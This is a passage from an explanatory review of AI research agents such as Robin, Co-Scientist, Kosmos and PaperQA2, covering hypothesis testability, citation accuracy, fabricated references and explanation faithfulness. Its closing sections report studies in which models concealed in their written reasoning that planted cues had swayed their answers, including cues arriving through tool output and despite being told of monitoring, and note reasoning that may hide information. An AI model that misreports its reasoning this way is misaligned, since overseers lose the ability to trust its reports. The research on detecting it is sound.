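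Ghareeb and colleagues applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin suggested increasing phagocytosis, the process by which cells engulf and digest debris, in the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells at the back of the eye. The team tested Robin's top five candidates (four single drugs and one combination). *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) gives the number as ten. One candidate, Y-27632, increased phagocytosis. Robin then proposed measuring which genes the drug affects, and the results showed a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells.

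Robin also used the first results to propose more drugs, and the team tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Finch, Robin's data-analysis agent, found that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold over a control. A human analysis of the experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. The version of the paper that *Nature* published in May 2026 gives a 1.89-fold increase, according to *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026).

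All three figures support the hypothesis that ripasudil increases phagocytosis, even though they differ by as much as fourfold, because the hypothesis doesn't specify the size of the increase. If Robin had predicted that ripasudil would at least double phagocytosis, Finch's analysis would have confirmed the prediction and the other two would have contradicted it.

The comparison between the two drugs is also loose. Ghareeb and colleagues wrote that ripasudil outperformed Y-27632, but they used doses from the literature, which were 100 micromolar for ripasudil and only 20 for Y-27632. They acknowledged that a definitive comparison would need more doses and longer exposure.

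Robin's work contains at least two hypotheses. One is that ripasudil increases phagocytosis in cultured cells, and another is that it would slow or reverse the disease in patients. The experiments tested only the first, and the second could be false even if the first is true. The 2025 preprint's abstract nevertheless describes ripasudil as "a novel treatment". By contrast, *Nature*'s press release, in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), notes that such treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns about this kind of mistake, in which people treat a laboratory-ready hypothesis as a broader discovery.

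### Co-Scientist's leukaemia drug

Google's Co-Scientist starts from a research goal written in plain words. Its agents write hypotheses, criticise and rewrite them, and rank them in a tournament of simulated debates. The result is a structured document with sections on recent findings, rationale, experimental design and validation, among others, according to Wu and Rajtmajer. It is a hypothesis in the sense of a proposal that contains a testable sentence.

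Gottweis and colleagues, who developed Co-Scientist, published their results in *Nature* on the same day as Robin's. When they asked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, Co-Scientist proposed KIRA6 without further human input. KIRA6 blocks an enzyme that helps cells cope with stress, and nobody had tested it on this cancer. *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* reports that in laboratory tests KIRA6 killed leukaemia cells at concentrations up to 18 times lower than those that harmed healthy control cells.

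Including healthy cells makes this a much better test than killing cancer cells alone, because many poisons kill cancer cells in a dish. "Up to 18" is still the best case, and results in a dish may not hold in patients. The system also proposed drug targets for liver fibrosis and a mechanism behind antimicrobial resistance.

Google has since used the system outside biomedicine. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (2026), Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues connected Co-Scientist to a semi-automated reactor and had it design a safer way to make MXenes, a family of very thin layered materials. The run produced a layered material with key structural similarities to MXenes. This is encouraging, but "similar" also needs a threshold before a claim that uses it can fail a test.

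### When experts carried out the ideas

The laboratory tests of Robin and Co-Scientist covered a few hand-picked candidates and did not compare the systems with human scientists. For a controlled comparison, we have to rely on two studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford, who used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that newer ones have long surpassed.

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 natural language processing researchers to each write one idea for a new way of prompting language models. An AI system produced ideas on the same topics, and a language model rewrote all the ideas in one style to disguise their origin. In 298 blind reviews, 79 experts rated the AI ideas as more novel, at 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84 for the human ideas. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could easily have been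 due to chance.

The human ideas may not have been the writers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 came up with theirs on the spot, and on average they placed their idea at about the top 43% of their own past work. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split the reviewers into halves and compared which ideas each half rated best and worst. Agreement was 56.1%, compared with 50% by chance.

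Si's group then had people carry the ideas out. In the follow-up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who completed 24 AI projects and 19 human ones. They spent 103 hours each on average and wrote short papers, which 58 experts reviewed without knowing where the ideas came from. The scores are out of 10:

| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
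|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four ratings at the start and lower on all four at the end. Their scores fell more than those of the human ideas, and this difference was statistically significant on every rating. The final gap between the two groups was not significant, at least when each idea counts once, so the study does not establish that the human ideas were better.

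Some of the fall may also be due to luck. The 24 AI ideas started with an average expected effectiveness of 6.0, compared with about 5.5 for AI ideas in the first study. If the 24 had scored higher partly because their reviewers were generous, their scores would tend to drop when they were reviewed again. That might explain half a point of the nearly two-point fall.

Si and colleagues looked for other explanations. Six AI ideas had called for evaluation by people, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Excluding these six ideas did not change the result. The reviewers' comments are more informative. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that the method would work, and one wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Afterwards, they could see that some methods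 barely beat a simple baseline.

The template for the ideas probably encouraged this. It had fields for the problem, the motivation, the method, a step-by-step experiment plan, examples and a fallback plan. No field covered the size of the expected effect or a result that would count against the idea, so reviewers had to define success for themselves.

More recent work has partly moved on from rating single ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the spread of AI ideas with the spread of ideas in human papers. Variety was already a problem in 2024, when only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas that Claude generated for each topic were distinct. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which maps research projects as graphs of questions, results and insights, highlights a question that Si's group left open, which is how to use the results of experiments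 to generate better ideas. Robin's second round of drugs is a small example of such feedback.

### How a bad hypothesis shows itself

Some hypotheses are worded so that no result could refute them. In an example quoted by Wu and Rajtmajer, a system called SciAgents predicts that adding biomimetic materials (materials modelled on living things) to microfluidic chips will "significantly enhance their heat transfer performance and biocompatibility". The prediction doesn't specify how large the improvement should be, or what to conclude if heat transfer improves but biocompatibility gets worse, though its technical detail makes it sound precise. The proposal also includes the claim that a scale-like structure "can be engineered" into the chips, which a failed attempt would not refute because another attempt might succeed. Anyone can spot this problem by asking what result would make the author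 give up the hypothesis.

Other hypotheses restate known work. In Si's first study, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to argue that an idea was not new. Robin's first success was partly a restatement, since its search had found a paper showing that Y-27632 helps some human retinal cells engulf debris. The new part was proposing this type of drug for dry macular degeneration because of that effect. Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine said in *Nature* that the successful hypotheses from both Robin and Co-Scientist largely recombine published facts. Andrew White, one of Robin's developers, had already heard the complaint that ripasudil was obvious in retrospect. He said in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that people can debate this but patients will benefit in the end. A hypothesis that recombines known facts can be useful, and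 it can still be wrong. Testing a restatement that the system presents as new wastes an experiment, so a search for prior work has to come before any laboratory work.

A hypothesis can be worded so that two careful readers would test it differently, and this flaw is hard to notice. Wu and Rajtmajer's *From Philosophy to NLU* gives an example from a dataset: "There is an association between social media use and bad mental health outcomes." One reader might survey teenagers about anxiety while another compares hospital records of adults, and both could be right even if they got opposite results.

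Si's second study gives a rough measure of how much readers fill in. The researchers made about three changes to each idea, whether it came from a human or an AI, mostly to details such as datasets, prompts and measurements. Si's group dropped one other idea because it was so vague that the person assigned to it had to invent the method. Robin suggested feeding the cells fluorescent fragments of light-sensing cells, but its developers used fluorescent beads because those were available. A cell might treat the two differently, so the change slightly altered the hypothesis under test.

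Researchers can easily check whether a hypothesis is worded clearly enough to test. Before any experiment, they can give the sentence to two people, or two separate runs of a model, and ask each to write down the test and the result that would count against the hypothesis. If the answers differ, the sentence needs more work.

### When vagueness helps

Early in research, such precision can be a mistake. Wu and Rajtmajer acknowledge that ambiguity about hypotheses was once acceptable, "even perhaps productive". They do not develop the point, but Robin's work illustrates it. "Increasing phagocytosis might help" is too vague to test, since it names no drug, dose or outcome, but it was a good starting point because it left room for many kinds of drug. One suggestion was KL001, an experimental compound that acts on the cells' daily rhythm. Rodriques and colleagues know of no earlier proposal to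 increase phagocytosis in this way. A hypothesis restricted to drugs like Y-27632 would have excluded KL001.

The liver-cancer example has the same trade-off. Researchers shouldn't choose twelve-month survival and a 10-point difference before learning whether the two drugs interact at all, and a small exploratory study might show that a different outcome matters more. They can explore with a vague hypothesis, but they need to settle on a precise one before the experiment that tests it. Otherwise they could wait for the data and then choose whichever population or outcome looks best.

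## Backing a claim and placing it in the literature

Once a hypothesis has survived a test, researchers can present it as a claim, backed by evidence from their own data and other people's papers. The writer, human or machine, has to find the relevant work, judge whether it supports the claim, word the claim no more broadly than the evidence allows, cite sources correctly, and say what is new. Search has made AI systems good at finding papers, but they are less reliable at interpreting them.

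### Finding the relevant passages

Language models that answer from memory often cite papers that do not exist. In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) had several models answer research questions without searching and list the papers they relied on. GPT-4o listed about five papers per answer in biomedicine, and 95% of them did not exist. In computer science, 79% did not exist. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first retrieves passages and the model then writes its answer from them.

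OpenScholar, a system from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and others, works this way. Its store holds 45 million open-access papers, cut into blocks of 250 words. A small neural network computes an embedding for each block, which is a list of numbers chosen so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. OpenScholar computes an embedding for the question too, picks the 100 closest blocks, and adds results from a keyword search and a web search. The embedding search is fast because the network processed the blocks in advance, but it never compares a block's wording directly with the question. A second network, called a reranker, makes that comparison and scores each candidate for relevance. The highest-scoring candidates go to the language model, with no more than three from any one paper.

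The model writes a draft in which each citation points to a passage. It then writes up to three comments on the draft (for instance, that results from another type of task are missing), searches again if a comment requires it, and revises the draft. Finally, it looks for statements that still need a citation and adds one where a passage supports the statement.

Asai and colleagues scored the citations with two measures. Precision, $P$, is the share of citations that support their sentence and are needed there. Recall, $R$, is the share of sentences needing support that get it. The F1 score combines the two:

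$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An answer with a precision of 50% and a recall of 40% scores about 44%. OpenScholar, running on a small model that the team had trained, scored 48% on computer science questions, and only 28% without the reranker. It invented no references, since it cites passages that it has retrieved. But a score of 48% means that many sentences still had a real paper behind them that did not support them, or no paper at all. (The measure is a little harsh, because a sentence gets no credit for a citation in the sentence next to it.)

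PaperQA2, the FutureHouse agent, is freer to change its approach as it works. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, gave it separate tools for searching, gathering evidence, following citations and answering, and a language model chooses which to use next. If a search finds few relevant papers, the agent can try other keywords. It can also look at the papers that a useful paper cites and later papers that cite it. A language model summarises what each promising passage says that is relevant to the question and scores its relevance, so the agent can consider much more text than would fit into one prompt.

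Skarlinski and colleagues tested PaperQA2 on 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings that appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. When PaperQA2 gave an answer, it was right 85% of the time. People who had a PhD in biology or a related science, or were studying for one, were right on 74% of the questions they answered. They had about a week to work and earned a cash reward for each correct answer. Over all the questions, PaperQA2 got 66% right and the people got 68%, because PaperQA2 more often replied that it had too little information. This tradeoff suits a scientist, who can follow up an admitted gap more easily than a hidden error.

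In 70% of comparisons, experts also preferred answers from the GPT-4o version of OpenScholar to ones that other experts had each spent about an hour writing, mainly because OpenScholar's answers covered more. They complained that the system sometimes cited outdated or minor papers instead of the ones that people in the field would name. *Nature* accepted the OpenScholar paper in early 2026. According to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), the work has since contributed to two successors, Asta and DR Tulu, which searches in several steps.

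### Deciding whether a source supports the claim

SciFact, the 2020 dataset that Gómez-Pérez wanted to build on, treated backing a claim as a labelling task. It has about 1,400 biomedical claims written by experts, abstracts that support or contradict them, and the sentences that show why. Asai and colleagues hid the abstracts, so a system had to find its own evidence. GPT-4o without search labelled 78% of the claims correctly as true or false, but its citation score was zero. With OpenScholar's search, it labelled 81% correctly, and its citation score rose to 57%.

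So search barely improved the verdicts but made it possible to check many of them. SciFact is now mainly of historical interest, because labeling a single sentence true or false is a small part of backing a claim and placing it in the literature. Real claims often depend on details in the body of several papers, and those papers may disagree.

Skarlinski and colleagues came closer to the real task with ContraCrow. It extracts the claims from a paper and uses PaperQA2 to look for work that contradicts them. In 93 randomly chosen biology papers, it found on average about 35 claims per paper and judged that the literature contradicted 2.3 of them. Experts who read its evidence and reasoning agreed with 70% of the contradictions they checked.

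Experts agreed with ContraCrow on only 60% of claims when they saw the same passages without its reasoning. ContraCrow's explanations may have swayed the first group, though the second test also used a different mix of claims. The experts agreed with one another on only 76% of claims, even though they had read the same passages.

A contradiction doesn't always mean somebody made a mistake. ContraCrow flagged a 1985 paper's statement that a protein called GBP occurs only in the fluid interior of certain human cells. Later studies found such proteins in other parts of the cell. The old paper may have reported its own experiment correctly, but a scientist who cited it today for where GBP occurs would be wrong. A claim can also lack evidence without being contradicted. Skarlinski's team wrote 42 statements that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied, and ContraCrow correctly answered "lack of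 evidence" for 98% of them.

### Claiming no more than the evidence allows

Suppose a trial finds that patients who took a drug lived longer than those who did not. Summarising this as "the drug prolongs life" drops the past tense and the mention of patients, so the claim now seems to cover everyone. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for this kind of change in 4,900 summaries by ten language models. Even when the prompt asked for accuracy, most models generalised more broadly than the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The models' summaries were also nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain broad generalisations. The newer models in the study tended to do worse than the earlier ones, so progress alone may not fix the problem, though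 all of these models are old by now.

An AI scientist has more room to overreach than a summariser, because it draws its own conclusions. Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research objective, and works for up to 12 hours. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, report that it reads about 1,500 papers and runs about 42,000 lines of code in an average run, and that every statement in its reports cites either a paper or a piece of analysis. To see how well the statements held up, the team took 102 of them from three reports and asked expert scientists to judge each one:

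| Kind of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| From the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis (interpreting or combining results) | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

(Mitchener and colleagues give the percentages. The counts are the only ones adding up to 102 that fit.)

One of the failed syntheses concerned mice whose body temperature had dropped. A certain type of fat made up 31.0% of one group of membrane lipids in the cold mice and 30.0% in mice that the researchers had kept warm. Kosmos described this as a "modest yet coherent shift" and interpreted it as an adaptation that could protect cell membranes. The expert objected that the untreated mice fell in between, at 30.6%, and that such a small change might not affect the membranes at all. The interpretation could be too strong even if the measurement was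 correct, and the cautious words "modest" and "could" did not fix that.

Some errors were more basic. In one data statement, Kosmos reported a strong and significant correlation, but the expert found no significant correlation in the same data. Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice. An AI scientist also fails at explanation when its conclusion contradicts its own data.

The evaluation included only 19 synthesis statements, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The standard for them was also lenient, because the experts judged only whether each interpretation was reasonable given the rest of the report. The experts could not see the papers and code that Kosmos had cited, so the evaluation measures whether the statements were right, but not whether the citations lead to the evidence.

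A typical discovery in a Kosmos report rests on 25 claims. At the overall rate, about five of these would be wrong, and the reader wouldn't know which. Judging by the table, the first place to look is probably wherever the text interprets a result. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

### Citing real papers

AI systems can cite sources at least as accurately as people. Skarlinski and colleagues asked experts to grade statements from Wikipedia articles on human genes and from articles on the same genes by the AI system PaperQA2, without telling them which were which. The cited sources supported 86% of PaperQA2's statements that had citations and 71% of Wikipedia's. About half of PaperQA2's 23 unsupported statements were reasoning errors, and most of the others were probably true but had the wrong citation.

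Many researchers, however, seem to use chatbots for references without checking them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some references never match a known work, because of misprints or gaps in the databases, so the team measured how far the unmatched share had risen since before ChatGPT. In simplified form, the number of invented references in month $t$ is

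$$\text{invented}_t \approx (u_t - u_0) \times N_t$$

where $u_t$ is the unmatched share that month, $u_0$ is the share before ChatGPT, and $N_t$ is the number of references. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on the preprint archive arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which holds mostly social science and law. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four archives they studied took in 146,932 invented references in 2025.

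A second audit, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, counted references that failed every check. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that in 2023, one in 2,828 biomedical papers cited a nonexistent work. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Topaz said in HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* that 18 of the 30 references in one paper were fabricated.

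Both audits covered PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, and found a steep rise in invented references, but their rates differ widely. Zhao and colleagues' rate for August 2025 works out at roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers, while Topaz's group found 51 per 10,000 in the last quarter of that year. Zhao's method would count references that went unmatched for any other new reason as invented, and Topaz's could miss invented references that resemble a real paper.

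Detection errors can easily outnumber the invented references that researchers are trying to count. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) put the rate of invented references in survey papers about AI at 17%. A recheck of the source files of 50 surveys lowered it to about 0.14%. The trend is safer to rely on than any single percentage.

Peer review does not reliably catch invented references, even at leading AI conferences. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented references that the detection company GPTZero found in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 papers with such references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations*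 (2026) reports that the number of invented references at a computing education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to their journal versions and found that 85% of the invented references remained. Corrections are rare. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his group flagged remain uncorrected.

An invented reference shows that the writer never opened the source, though the sentence citing it may still be true. These audits also can't detect a real paper that fails to support the sentence citing it, which was the more common fault in OpenScholar and PaperQA2. Detecting that fault requires reading the paper, while software can check that a paper exists by looking up its title in a database.

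### Saying what is new

One earlier paper can refute the claim that a result is new, but no search can fully establish it, because earlier work may use different words or belong to another field.

AI-written research sometimes fails this test badly. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to search actively for the sources of 50 research documents that language models had written. The experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it without credit, and the researchers whose work had been used confirmed the cases. Plagiarism software is little help because a model can restate a method step by step without copying a sentence. A reviewer who isn't looking for a source may mistake such a document for original work.

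A literature search cannot find unpublished work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, then said that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial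 intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

Both accounts could be true, since two groups that search the same public databases can find the same pattern. Similarly, when Kosmos's developers gave it data from a then unpublished study of brain cooling in mice, it reached the same main conclusion as the original researchers without seeing their manuscript. But those researchers had also supplied the question, which greatly narrowed the search. It also matters who chose where to look in the enzyme case.

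The dispute confuses who found the system first with whether Claude found it independently. Dated notes or conversations could show when the Copenhagen team had the result. To settle the second question, outsiders would need to see the instructions people gave the agents and what the agents did with them. Even a perfect search of the published literature would answer neither question. An AI scientist can therefore honestly report that it found no published precedent, and should say where it searched. As of early October 2026, nobody knew what the enzyme system does.

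### Following one sentence to its source

Suppose an AI system writes, "A common gene variant predicts how well metformin works," and cites a 2011 paper. (Metformin is a diabetes drug. The sentence is made up, but the studies are real.) A reader can check it in five steps:

1. Look up the title, authors and journal together. Invented references often combine real names and real journals into a paper that does not exist.
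2. Find the passage that is supposed to support the sentence, and read what comes before and after it.
3. Compare the passage with the sentence: whom the researchers studied, what they measured, how large the effect was and how sure they were. The 2011 study was about people who already had type 2 diabetes, so the sentence is too broad.
4. See whether the passage reports the paper's own result or repeats somebody else's. If it repeats one, go to the original.
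5. Search for corrections and for later papers that cite this one.

The last step turns up a disagreement between studies, which Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* uses to show how much study design matters. The 2011 paper found the effect in two groups of patients and offered a plausible mechanism. A year later, the Diabetes Prevention Program tested the same variant in people with pre-diabetes and found no effect. Then a 2012 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) combined five groups of patients and found the effect again.

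Counting papers for and against is a bad way to settle this, since a large study tells us more than a small one. A standard meta-analysis weights each result by its precision. If study $i$ estimates an effect $\hat\theta_i$ with standard error $s_i$, the pooled estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \hat\theta_i / s_i^2}{\sum_i 1/s_i^2}$$

Suppose a small study finds a benefit of 8 points with a standard error of 4, and a large one finds a benefit of 1 point with a standard error of 1. Their plain average is 4.5, but the pooled estimate is about 1.4.

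The formula assumes that the studies estimate the same effect. Here they may not, because a variant could change how metformin works in people with diabetes but not in people who are only at risk. If so, an average over both groups would not describe the effect in either, and the careful response is to narrow the claim to people with type 2 diabetes and cite the negative study next to it.

Combining evidence is harder still when studies use different methods and measure different things, because there is no common effect to average. *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature* addresses this problem in one branch of brain research. It uses several language models to score how far each paper supports a hypothesis, in terms that an ontology defines in advance. These judgements are easier to compare and repeat than those in an ordinary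 review. But agreement between the models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts, because the models probably learned from much of the same text and may share its mistakes.

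## Explaining a result

Even when the evidence supports a claim, a scientist will want to know why the result holds and how the AI system arrived at it. These questions need separate tests, because an explanation can pass either one and fail the other. A prediction test checks whether the explanation helps the scientist predict new cases, and a faithfulness test checks whether it describes what actually led the system to its answer.

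Suppose a model correctly sorts 20 compounds by whether they dissolve in water. It explains that compounds with many hydroxyl groups, which bond easily with water, tend to dissolve. The rule is sound, and a chemist who reads it can make a good guess about another compound. But the model took its answers from the file names, which included labels such as "soluble_07". Its explanation passes the prediction test but fails the faithfulness test. "I went by the file names" would have been faithful, but it wouldn't help the chemist predict whether a compound in an unlabelled file dissolves.

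However, that honest answer would help the chemist predict the model, which will presumably make errors when someone mislabels a file. So an explanation's usefulness also depends on whether the recipient wants to predict the world or the system.

### Explaining to a novice

Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BoxingGym*, measured how well explanations help with predicting the world. They built ten small simulated worlds, based on models from fields such as ecology, medicine and psychology. A test of explanation runs like this:

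1. A user sets a goal in plain words, such as predicting the size of a falcon population at a given time.
2. A language model acting as the scientist chooses an experiment, for instance a time at which to count the falcons, and the simulation returns a result. The scientist does this ten times.
3. The scientist explains its findings in ordinary language, within a length limit.
4. A second language model, the novice, reads the explanation without seeing any of the data, and predicts new outcomes.

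The novice was always GPT-4o, a model from 2024. To compare worlds with different units, Gandhi and colleagues standardised the errors:

$$\text{standardised error} = \frac{\epsilon - \epsilon_0}{\sigma_0}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error of the prediction, $\epsilon_0$ is the error from always guessing the average outcome, and $\sigma_0$ reflects how much outcomes vary in that world. A score of zero is no better than guessing the average, and a negative score is better. The table gives the average scores over five runs for six of the worlds, with GPT-4o as the scientist too:

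| World | Scientist, before any experiment | Scientist, after ten | Novice, with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon population | 1.95 | −0.57 | −0.65 |
| Spread of a disease | 0.54 | −1.06 | −1.08 |
| Predators and prey | 0.38 | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| Survival after a mastectomy | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Moral judgements | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Strength of a signal | 0.30 | 0.59 | 4.75 |

In the falcon and disease worlds, the novice predicted as well as the scientist, so a few sentences were enough to pass on what the scientist had learned. In the predator-prey world, nearly all the benefit disappeared. In the last three worlds, the novice did worse, on average, than the same model had done with no data. The explanation may not be the only cause. In the mastectomy world, the scientist's own predictions got worse after its experiments, so it may have clearly explained a mistaken belief.

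Giving the scientist agent a formal tool did not reliably help. In another version, the agent wrote a statistical model as a program, fitted it to the data, and used it when explaining. The novice's error fell slightly for moral judgements, from 0.68 to 0.56, but rose from −1.08 to 0.58 for the disease. Gandhi and colleagues noticed that the agent tended to choose overly simple formulas.

These averages are also unstable. The novice's 4.75 for signal strength has a standard error of 4.51, so a few very bad runs could explain it. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) ran newer agents on seven of the worlds, but dropped the scores for explaining to a novice because they varied so much, and reported only the agents' own predictions. Murphy's agent predicted at least as well as the program-writing agent in all five of the simpler worlds, but these results don't measure whether it explained any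 better.

If an AI scientist hands over its data without an explanation, the data may not be enough. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* They had GPT-4o work out hidden rules, such as "some number of As followed by the same number of Bs", by choosing its own test cases. They then gave those cases and results to a fresh instance of GPT-4o, without the analysis the first had written along the way. The second instance did worse on all three kinds of puzzle. Either the missing analysis mattered, or a model learns more by testing its own guesses than by reading about somebody else's tests. The experiment cannot fully separate these explanations, but in both cases the data alone was a poor substitute.

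### Planting a cue

A faithfulness test needs some independent knowledge of what influenced the system. Researchers usually get it by planting the influence themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to one answer, such as a remark that the user thinks it is C. If the model switches to C, the cue probably made the difference. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning, the step-by-step text it produces before answering, admits this:

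$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switches where the reasoning admits using the cue}}{\text{all switches to the cued answer}}$$

In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue that had changed its answer in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models answered 498 questions with six kinds of cue, and a cue changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. A model's training affected its rate more than its size did.

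A scientist who reads only the final answer learns much less than one who also reads the reasoning. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the written reasoning but in only 28.6% of the answers that followed. The scoring is also rough, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between models therefore mean little.

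Young also cites a test on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. In research, helpful hints are probably the bigger problem. A model may come across the published answer to a question and then write a derivation as if it had worked the answer out alone. The answer would be right, but it would not independently confirm the published result.

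AI scientists get much of their information from tools that fetch papers and files, and cues that arrive this way are harder to trace. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models cues about what a user would like to hear, for example on a county's vote about resettling Afghan refugees. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output. Some cues stated the preference, and others left the model to infer it from emails or notes. The researchers counted reasoning as faithful only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer, a stricter standard than mentioning the cue.

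All 15 models met this standard less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from a user message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. The models also met the standard less often when they had to infer the cue. The topics were political and ethical, but an agent that reads a laboratory's notes could pick up the director's favourite hypothesis in the same way.

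### Predicting the model from its explanation

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) objects that planted cues will stop being useful. As models get better at ignoring crude cues, the cues will change fewer answers, and researchers will have little left to score. The paper proposes a test based on predicting the model's own behavior.

A model reads a short description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then guesses what the first will say about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_{\text{without}}$ and $A_{\text{with}}$ are the shares of correct guesses, the score is

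$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

If the second model is right 80% of the time without explanations and 84% with them, the gain is 20%, because the explanations removed a fifth of its errors. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the gain was between 11% and 37%. Models' explanations of their own answers also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models. This suggests that a model has some information about its own reasons that an outside observer lacks.

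Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five models that were guessing. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men again, so the stated principle can't have been the whole reason.

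*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical and considers it unlikely that such explanations reflect genuine introspection. It also notes that a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice, so a single run proves little. Even in tests with planted cues, some answers would have changed without the cue. The two positions are partly compatible, because an explanation can be informative about a model's behaviour without being a report of what happened inside it, and predicting the behaviour is enough for many practical purposes. But the 18 models were answering yes-or-no questions about patients, employees and moral dilemmas, and a research project that takes hours offers many more places for an explanation to leave something out.

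### What the developers disclose

Open-weight models are easier for outsiders to test than the most capable models, whose full written reasoning developers usually keep private. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. They list three ways written reasoning can be unfaithful. A model may reach an answer first and write a justification afterwards. It may need to write something to reach the answer, even though the words do not describe the computation. Its wording may also contain hidden information. Tests with planted cues detect only the first, and no developer reports a set of tests that covers all three.

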